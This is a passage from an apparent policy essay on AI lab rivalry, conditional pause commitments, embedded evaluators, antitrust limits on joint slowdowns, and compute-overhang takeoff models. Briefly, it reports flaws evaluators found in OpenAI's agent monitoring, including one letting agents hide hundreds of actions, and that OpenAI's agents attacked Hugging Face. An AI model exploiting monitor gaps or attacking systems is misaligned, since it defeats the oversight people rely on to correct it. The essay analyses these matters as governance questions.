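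These percentages illustrate the model and don't predict anything about real labs. Enmity in the model is how much a company would lose if its rival won, so a company that would lose most of its revenue has high enmity even if the two chief executives are friends. A windfall clause, which is a promise to share extreme profits from AI, might therefore lower enmity more than a better relationship would.

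### What later models change

Later work supports the point about the number of teams but complicates the one about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry into more firms moves resources towards speed, and one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does next. Labs that want to slow down together have to keep checking on each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them.

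In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high risk of disaster also rules out perpetual racing, while a low risk sustains it. If that holds for real labs, convincing a rival that the danger is serious could do as much to prevent perpetual racing as winning its trust. In his unpublished paper *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that labs are unlikely to end up with very low safety because they have better options, including enforceable agreements to publish safety research. This account of Ord's paper relies on an AI-generated abstract, so the details may be wrong.

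*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about rivalry. Human participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A friendly front-runner might therefore get little cooperation from a lab that is losing. But the experiment was a game, and its participants didn't have the lawyers, staff and reputation that a company has.

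How much friendliness matters also depends on who suffers from an accident. Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts everybody equally, but in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and pay less while bearing most of the risk themselves. A lab that expects to pay for its own accidents has a reason to be careful whatever it thinks of its rivals, so legal liability could partly substitute for friendliness.

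### What the labs have promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the strongest promise any lab has made to a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The two labs would then be working together, rather than racing, at the most dangerous moment.

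OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, so it could always find a reason not to act. By 2026 it seemed to have lost interest in stepping aside for a rival. A statement of principles it published that year doesn't mention doing so, as Euronews (2026) noticed, and describes OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it used to be. When Anthropic overtook it in revenue growth and valuation, OpenAI fought to win back the lead, according to Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*. This didn't break its promise, because commercial success isn't the same as being close to AGI. But in September its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the "AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that OpenAI hadn't shown that its new model met the Charter's definition. If leaders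 can declare AGI on a personal judgement, a promise that depends on who is closest to it is very hard to enforce.

OpenAI took a different approach in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous models, to let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit the damage, but one company's precautions still depend on those of its least careful competitor. The policy could discourage rivals from skipping safeguards, since they would gain less of an advantage, but only if they noticed and cared.

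Anthropic has made the opposite kind of conditional offer. In June 2026 it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) reports that the company wanted the world to have this option in case people started to lose control of AI. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July seem to have had a similar aim. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that those he had spoken to didn't want a pause yet but wanted to be able to have one later with a third party's support.

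OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that a more demanding deal had collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Under that deal, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two fiercest rivals, would have probed each other's models.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

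Offers that depend on what rivals do are worth little unless someone can check what those rivals are doing. Amodei therefore called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge.

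OpenAI had already tried a small version. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI's offices between 21 July and 11 August. In those three weeks, they found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this.

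The arrangements that followed Altman's pledge were narrower than he had promised. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes in detail:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking at whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
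- Transluce will spend about six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose well, but says the access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main job in Amodei's proposal. Anthropic therefore couldn't rely on these reviews to confirm that OpenAI had slowed down.

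How freely OpenAI's staff can talk to evaluators is also in dispute. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

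Anthropic's first choice of evaluator has a different weakness, its business ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and a sceptical rival would have more reason to believe their findings.

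### Whether antitrust law allows a joint slowdown

Even labs that trusted one another might not be legally able to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these include agreements among competitors to limit output, and that a joint pause looks a lot like one.

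The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on a model after it fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead assesses the risk of each:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs haven't agreed on anything |
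| The labs agree with one another to pause | High |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
| The law requires labs to pause | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they would also help prove that the labs had made an agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would hurt so many people outside the industry, but a company that lost the case could owe three times the damages.

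Officials have been more relaxed about sharing safety information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former heads of the Justice Department's antitrust division think existing law already allows real safety work. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. That statement is a good model for warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether rivals can discuss how fast to develop models or when to release them. This may be why OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver to talk about safety, while Amodei asked for a narrow one.

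On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that a deal to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the other companies' public support for Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers don't object to each company slowing down on its own. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that doesn't show that any illegal agreement existed. The same month, four non-profits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing any new models.

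Congress could solve most of this. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would give AI labs limited antitrust exemptions for security work, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). A law requiring every leading lab to slow down would be simpler and would remove the need for them to trust one another.

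### Incumbents and concentrated power

Many people suspect that the labs want to limit competition for their own benefit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from challengers.

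The timing adds to the suspicion, because by November Anthropic was planning a share listing that could value it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A joint slowdown would let the leading labs spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer, which investors might like. But it would help the company in front more than the ones trying to catch up. OpenAI had just spent months trying to overtake Anthropic, so its support for a slowdown is evidence against a plot to freeze the market. That evidence is only mild, because OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

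A good test of a proposed rule is whether it also restrains the companies proposing it. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would leave smaller competitors free to catch up, while expensive requirements for every developer would protect the leaders. Shared safety standards are harder to judge. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can pass it. Letting smaller companies and outside experts help write the standards would reduce that danger.

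The enmity model can't account for the danger of concentrated power. It treats any successful AI as safe for the world, so merging teams looks like an improvement. But a company with the only superintelligent AI could be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what it was told. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is for nobody to have the ring. That is a good argument against the merger that OpenAI's Charter comes close to promising. Sharing safety research or slowing down together wouldn't concentrate power in the same way, because the labs would stay separate.

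### Whether a friendly group would provoke China

If American labs became friendlier with one another, they might also become a more united opponent for China. This objection has some basis in how both sides already talk. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, with authoritarian governments left for later, and Anthropic also wants those democracies to keep their lead. The Decoder compared an earlier Amodei essay to a Cold War playbook, and Beijing used the same phrase in September.

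In the enmity model, the effect could go either way. With *µ* still at 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60–72% chance of disaster, depending on what they know. If they merged into two blocs with an enmity of 1, the chance would fall slightly, to 50–67%. But if there were three teams instead of five, the same merger would raise the chance from 33–63% to 50–67%. Each country has only a few leading labs, so making the two countries more hostile could easily cancel the benefit of fewer competitors.

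Researchers in the two countries talk to each other. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. At a summit in Seoul two months later, the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

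These contacts show that people on both sides can agree on what would be dangerous. But many of the participants were academics and policy staff, who don't decide how fast a company trains its models. All three events also happened before Anthropic accused several Chinese labs of copying Claude on a huge scale, which probably strained relations.

Chinese labs are unlikely to stop caring who wins, and they couldn't slow down jointly with American labs without inspections that both governments accept. Sharing safety research is much easier, because an American lab can publish it without trusting anybody. In Gan's model, sharing it also greatly reduced the danger from Chinese labs. American labs would have to leave out findings that also made models more capable, and those aren't always easy to identify.

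A leader might offer more than safety research in return for restraint. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper, finds that sharing some technology can persuade a follower to hold back in some cases where paying it wouldn't. Sometimes this works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. American policy is moving away from sharing, with tighter chip controls and a campaign against distillation, so any such offer would have to come from the government.

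## What a compute overhang is, and how large it could grow

The other main objection to a pause would apply even if the US had no rival. If companies stop training stronger models but keep installing chips, they will end the pause with far more compute than they had at the start, which they could use to make up for lost time. The pause would then delay stronger models by less than its full length, and progress after it would be faster than if nobody had paused.

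People call this stock of compute an overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, says an overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. He suggests measuring it by how much larger their training runs could become.

There are also algorithmic overhangs, which are better methods that nobody has tried at full scale, and capability overhangs, which are abilities that existing models have but people haven't learned to use. During a pause, chips pile up, and untried methods may too if researchers can still work on them. The capability overhang should shrink, because customers have time to discover what existing models can do.

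Some ways of slowing AI don't create a compute overhang. AI Impacts points out that making compute more expensive, or slowing the spread of ideas, doesn't leave labs with chips they are forbidden to use. If labs kept training and only stopped releasing models, they would build up unreleased models instead of unused compute.

### From spare hardware to an argument against pausing

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "hardware overhang" for a situation in which, by the time somebody writes software as capable as a person, there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies. This could happen without a pause. More recently, a reader of AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight, so the training chips alone could have run more than a thousand copies.

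The idea entered the policy debate in 2023, after an open letter asked for a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate that the Center for Effective Altruism hosted that year among people who all thought AI was dangerous. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. One reason was that such a pause would slow algorithmic research only slightly and wouldn't slow hardware progress at all, so half a year of gradual progress would arrive in one jump when it ended.

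Two participants raised a stronger form of the objection against longer pauses. Nora Belrose argued that countries outside the pause would start to catch up, and that pressure to end the pause quickly would make it hard to lift gradually. Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international enforcement.

The AI Futures Project favours slowing down, but it also warns that unused compute is "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff when an international agreement dissolves. It worries less about domestic pacing, which it thinks could gain a year or so at most. An international agreement could last for years or decades and leave far more compute unused.

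### Resuming the old pace or jumping ahead

Suppose a company's biggest training run uses half its chips for three months, and its total compute doubles every six months. When a pause begins, the company stops training, but the chips it has ordered keep arriving and it uses them to serve customers. When the pause ends a year later, the company has four times as much compute. If it again uses half its chips for a three-month training run, that run will be four times as large as its biggest run before the pause.

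Without the pause, the company could have done a run of that size on the same date, but it would also have trained a model half as large six months earlier and learned from it. The pause removes the earlier, smaller runs but doesn't increase the size of the final one.

It is less clear whether capability would jump as much as compute. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves the lab permanently a year behind where it would have been. In the other, progress follows an underlying curve that the lab returns to as soon as it can train again, so the pause has almost no long-run effect. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual effect would fall between the two but doesn't know where.

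He suggests imagining that somebody had done a training run in 2018 as large as GPT-4's. If the resulting model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a lab could jump ahead after a pause. If it would have been much worse, labs need the methods they learn in the intervening years, and chips can't replace those.

Suppose, using MIRI's median estimate of algorithmic progress, that the compute needed for a given capability normally falls 16-fold a year, while compute grows fourfold. Effective compute then grows 64-fold in a normal year, which is six doublings. A lab that came out of a one-year pause with four times the chips and no better methods would have two of those six doublings, so it could recover very roughly a third of the lost progress with its first big run. MIRI's figure probably includes some distillation, which would make methods look more important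 than they are, so the share recovered could be higher.

A lab would also miss the benefits of intermediate models, which AI Impacts lists as revenue, investment, staff, training data and AI tools that speed up research. A lab that hasn't released a better model for two years has less of all of these, which makes a full return to the old curve less likely.

### How much faster takeoff would be

Gan's work on pause agreements gives a way to put numbers on this. It measures capability, *F*, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. Capability rises at the speed

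φ(*F*) × √(research compute),

where φ(*F*) is how productive research is with models of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over that range, because better models do better research. At full speed a lab gives half its compute to research, and the period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year and research at any given capability becomes twice as fast.

Capability doesn't jump when a pause ends under this law. The lab starts from the model it had, but it moves faster because it has more chips. Getting from 0 to 1 takes a fixed total amount of research, however the lab spreads it over time, so a lab with faster research finishes sooner. If the pause comes at the start of the takeoff period and lasts *d* months, the period afterwards takes

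12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 / 2^(*d*/12)) months.

The 1.83 is 2^1.5 − 1, which reflects how much research speed grows over 18 months. Gan uses this formula for a country that secretly breaks a pause, but the arithmetic is the same for an open restart. It gives these results:

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Research speed at the same capability | Takeoff period after restart | Time spent in second half of capability range | Delay to end of takeoff |
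|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 18.0 months | 2.9 months | 0 |
| 6 months | 2× | 1.4× | 14.4 months | 2.5 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 2× | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 4× | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64× | 8× | 3.6 months | 0.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 60 months | 1,024× | 32× | 1.0 month | 0.2 months | 43.0 months |

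A two-year pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by only about a year. The lab catches up during takeoff, so after a one-year pause, the first improvement comes a full year late but the final milestone comes only about five months late.

AI Impacts describes two models of progress after a pause. After a one-year pause, a lab would reach its end point 12 months late if progress resumed at its old rate, or on time if the lab returned to its old curve. Gan's law gives a delay of 5.2 months, which is between the two but slightly closer to a full return to the old curve.

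A pause in the middle of takeoff would leave the lab less time to catch up. At full speed, capability reaches the halfway point after about 15 months, and the rest of takeoff takes just under three more. After a one-year pause at that point, the rest would take about a month and a half, so takeoff would end more than ten months late. A late pause therefore delays the end of takeoff about twice as much as an early one of the same length, although progress after it is still about twice as fast as it would have been without the pause.

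The speedup depends on the lab putting half its compute back into research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a lab restarting after a one-year pause could follow its original path exactly, 12 months late, by using an eighth of its compute for research. After a two-year pause, a thirty-second would be enough. Progress would resume at its old rate if something limited research to those shares, but a company in a hurry would have no reason to limit itself this way.

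The five-year result is much less believable than the others. It requires compute to grow 1,024-fold while nobody releases a better model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and 1,024 times that is over $15 trillion at constant prices. Computing gets cheaper over time, so the actual cost would be lower, but still enormous. The lab would then have to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in one month, which leaves no time for a training run of several months. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that wait by much. The formula is more useful for a pause of a year or two.

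### Whether companies would keep buying chips

Gan assumes that total compute grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how labs use it. Gan cites evidence that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year, since the early 2010s. But labs can increase training compute faster than total compute by giving training a larger share. In 2025, Epoch AI thought labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year this way for another year or two, but estimated that OpenAI's total compute was growing only about 2.2-fold a year. That estimate is based on spending, so it understates growth if each dollar buys more computing power than before. Even so, the growth Gan assumes for total compute may be somewhat high.

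Much of the compute for the next year or two is also hard to cancel, because labs have to start projects long before they can use the chips. Epoch AI gives these estimates of the wait:

| What a lab or its suppliers must do | Compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
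| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures are typical, but determined companies can beat them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre, which has more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

When a pause begins, builders will already be working on data centres due to open over the next year or two, and their owners would lose money by abandoning them. Compute would therefore probably keep growing at about its normal rate through a short pause. In a longer one, growth would depend on what companies order during the pause, when they have no new models to sell. If they stopped ordering, chip supply would stop growing after a couple of years and then take years to recover.

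Even without a pause, Epoch AI expects investors to expand compute in stages, checking the returns from each stage before paying for the next. It estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait for a new cluster. A trillion-dollar cluster that would arrive around 2030 on past trends would instead arrive around 2035. This 2025 forecast could prove too cautious, but slower growth would mean a smaller overhang from any given pause.

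Whether investors kept paying would depend on customer demand. In Gan's scenario, 45% of compute serves customers before the pause. If a pause moved all compute to serving customers and the total kept quadrupling every year, companies would have nearly nine times as much compute to sell after one year, 36 times as much after two and about 2,300 times as much after five. Lower prices and new uses might raise demand ninefold, but customers seem unlikely to pay for 2,300 times as much use of five-year-old models.

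Compute is already in short supply. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that buyers were waiting tens of weeks for Nvidia's H100 chips, and that xAI had given up on renting from Oracle for one model and bought its own chips to save time. Moonshot also had trouble replacing its rented chips in 2026. These shortages suggest that customers would quickly take up some of the compute that a pause freed. They also mean that there isn't much of an overhang today, because labs already use nearly everything they can get.

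But chips can also lose their users quickly, as happened at data centres in Asia when Washington tightened its rules on rented chips. A pause would end demand from frontier research wherever it applied, and such research makes up about half of demand in Gan's scenario.

### Whether labs could use the chips at once

A lab that resumed training after a pause would have to take chips away from serving customers. The same hardware can mostly do both, but training needs fast links between chips, and companies would have less reason to pay for those in data centres they built during a pause. Slower links matter less now that so much of training is reinforcement learning, which, like serving customers, mostly involves running a model.

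Contracts might be a bigger obstacle than hardware. After two years, hospitals, banks and software companies would depend on the extra capacity, and a lab that withdrew it would lose revenue. A lab might still withdraw the capacity if it expected a large advantage from finishing takeoff first.

Labs would also have to relearn how to train at scale. AI Impacts notes that a very large run goes better if the lab did one a tenth the size a year earlier, though nobody has measured how much better. Engineers would also leave during the pause, and the new chips would be unfamiliar. Relearning would delay later progress without slowing it. If it took three months after a one-year pause, compute would keep growing during those months, shortening the takeoff period from 11.2 months to 9.9. Takeoff would then end only about a month and a half later than it would without the relearning.

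Better algorithms would increase the overhang, but Gan's formula leaves out anything researchers discover during the pause. Most people in the 2023 debate had in mind a limit on the largest training runs, which would have let labs keep doing smaller experiments. The AI Futures Project's version of a pause, in which all compute serves customers, would stop most of those experiments too. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and some of their methods would probably help with training. AI Impacts adds that some algorithmic improvements only appear, or only help, at a larger scale. Research during a strict pause would therefore probably be much slower than normal, but it wouldn't stop.

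The same formula shows how much these assumptions matter. Each row changes one of them and gives the length of the takeoff period after the pause, in months:

| Assumption | After a 1-year pause | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 11.2 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Compute grows 2.2-fold a year | 13.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Compute stops growing two years into the pause | 11.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
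| Labs return only 25% of compute to research | 14.4 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Labs put 95% of compute into research | 8.8 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Training becomes twice as efficient each year of the pause | 8.6 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Takeoff would have taken 36 months without a pause | 26.0 | 17.5 | 3.4 |

After a one-year pause, takeoff still takes more than eight months in every version. After a two-year pause, it takes from under four months to almost ten in the 18-month scenarios. The pause shortens takeoff in all of them because each assumes that the lab ends up with more compute and can use it. The figures in the five-year column depend mostly on whether companies keep buying chips, the assumption with the least support.

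A pause achieves less delay if takeoff is slow. If takeoff would have lasted 36 months without a pause, a one-year pause postpones its end by only two months, because the lab has longer to use its extra chips.

### Whether it has happened with other technologies

If overhangs were common, other industries should have examples. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written at the end of 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for them and found none. He was looking for technologies that had improved steadily, stopped improving for an outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then quickly returned to the old trend because an important input had kept improving. He checked several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of different technologies, and the other with 21 case studies of technological records. He also considered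 products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. It made no significant progress between 1939, when industry shifted to war production, and 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime because air forces and then airlines wanted jets. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Very few people were trying to break the record, and with more money somebody might have built a jet car sooner.

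In other cases, progress slowed and then sped up, but not because a ban was imposed and later lifted. Optical cables stopped improving and then caught up with their earlier trend because one generation needed three engineering changes at once, while most others had needed only one. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it. The US did ban alcohol and later repeal the ban. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

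He also uses nuclear power to show that people don't normally expect an overhang. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules pushed costs up. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their earlier level. Nobody predicts that costs would fall roughly a million-fold, to where they would be if the 1960s trend had continued to the present.

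AI Impacts offers several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and a conference the next year replaced the ban with strict guidelines, some of which remain. Investors and students also take a ban as a sign that a field has a poor future. Money can return quickly when the ban ends, but people who have chosen other careers take longer. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for graphics chips, because AI is one of their biggest markets. Jet engines, by contrast, improved regardless of demand from racing cars, which make up almost none of the market. Heninger concludes that an overhang is plausible for AI but shouldn't be the default expectation, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

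Readers who replied to AI Impacts raised some good objections. One said that many technologies are limited by the pace of research into the technology itself, so there is no reason to expect a jump after a pause. AI may instead be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anybody trains a frontier model. Another said deep learning already has examples of such jumps, because researchers have often set new records soon after getting better hardware.

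A third suggested the naval treaty of 1922, which stopped the great powers from building new battleship fleets until it lapsed in 1936. Aircraft improved during that time, and the US then built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. Heninger found something like an overhang for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the others. The tonnage figures were unreliable, and the size of a navy depends mainly on whether its country expects a war.

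Heninger's search is decent evidence that overhangs aren't a general feature of technology. It is weaker evidence about AI, because he doesn't say how many of his graphs contained a pause with an outside cause and an input that kept improving. If there were only a handful, finding one partial overhang among them isn't reassuring. The land speed record also suggests checking whether the input has other buyers during the pause. AI chips would have them, at least for the first year or two, if the pause let companies keep serving customers.

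## What happens if a pause ends early

A pause ends early if companies resume capability research before anyone has finished the safety work that justified stopping, however long the pause has lasted. Six months might be enough to fix a known weakness in how a lab monitors its agents, while five years might be too little to learn how to align a superintelligence. Stored compute is most worrying if a pause ends early, because labs would then have more chips than before and little new knowledge of how to use them safely.

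### How a pause could end

The simplest way to end a pause is to set a fixed expiry date. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter was to last at least six months. Gan describes a much longer example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the US and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Whoever sets the date has to guess how long the safety work will take, and companies can plan their restart around that date.

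A change of government could end a pause with less warning. Even if Congress made a pause law, a later Congress could repeal it. Commercial pressure would probably weaken a pause more slowly, through exemptions. A lab might get permission to repair an old model, and then to improve it while making the repairs, until the pause was still formally in force but restricted little.

A rival's advance or a war could also persuade a government to restart. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds that a pause might exempt national security from the start. Research would then move from civilian companies to the military, which would be less open and perhaps less competent at safety work.

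The reason a pause ends affects how quickly companies speed up again. If it expires on schedule, the government can let them do so gradually. If it ends because China has nearly caught up, officials will want American labs to use every chip they have. Labs are therefore likely to have the least time for caution in the restarts that use the most stored compute.

### State hazard and step hazard

Whether a pause that ends early is worse than no pause depends on where the danger comes from. State hazard builds up each month a model stays in use, while step hazard comes from each move to a stronger model. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord calls step hazard transition risk, and Goff (2025) explains that it disappears once the new technology is established.

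Gan compares the two kinds of risk to the dangers of climbing a mountain. The danger from cold and thin air depends on how many days the climber spends high up, however far they move, while the danger of falling depends on the distance they cover.

In Gan's model, the danger in a given month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as models become more capable. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger from every later model. The monthly figures add up to a total *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The AI Futures Project's figure of 75% for a full-speed takeoff corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

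Gan assumes that state and step hazard each contribute half of that total, or about 0.69. If safety research achieves nothing and a lab takes twice as long over every stretch of progress, state hazard doubles to 1.39 because each model stays in use for twice as long. Step hazard stays at 0.69, so the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 88%. Going twice as fast would lower it to about 65%. In this model, slowing down helps only if people learn something useful in the extra time.

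### When a wasted pause still lowers the risk

By the same reasoning, a pause that teaches nobody anything should only add danger, but Gan finds an exception that depends on the stored compute. Chips keep arriving during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each of the more dangerous capability levels.

In Gan's scenario, waiting 12 months at the start of the takeoff period adds 0.028 to the total hazard, but the faster takeoff afterwards reduces it by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls from 75% to about 70%, even though safety research has achieved nothing.

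This works because the model in use during the pause is fairly safe. Its state hazard is about 0.24% a month, while that of the model at the end of takeoff is roughly 250 times as high. If the pause begins later, waiting is more dangerous because a stronger model is in use, but the time saved afterwards is worth only slightly more. For a year-long pause that begins 12.8 months into takeoff, the danger of waiting cancels out the benefit of the time saved, and starting any later raises the risk. By Gan's formulas, starting in month 15 would raise it from 75% to about 83%.

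If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the cutoff would be month 30. But a wasted pause at the start would then lower the risk by only 2.3 percentage points, about half as much as before.

The exception disappears if compute stops growing during the pause, because the lab then has nothing to catch up with. It also holds only if the danger ends when takeoff does, for example because the most advanced AI helps control the rest. If that AI stays dangerous, reaching it quickly is less of an advantage.

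### Whether faster progress is more dangerous

Gan also assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so a given gain in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. Bostrom doubts this. His list of ways a pause could do harm includes an overhang that leads to "explosive advances", which he considers riskier than steady progress. People would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to living with them.

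*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025; relevant passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026) gives the condition that decides this dispute, though it discusses technology in general. If speeding up only brings risky experiments forward, their total danger doesn't change. But if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition more dangerous.

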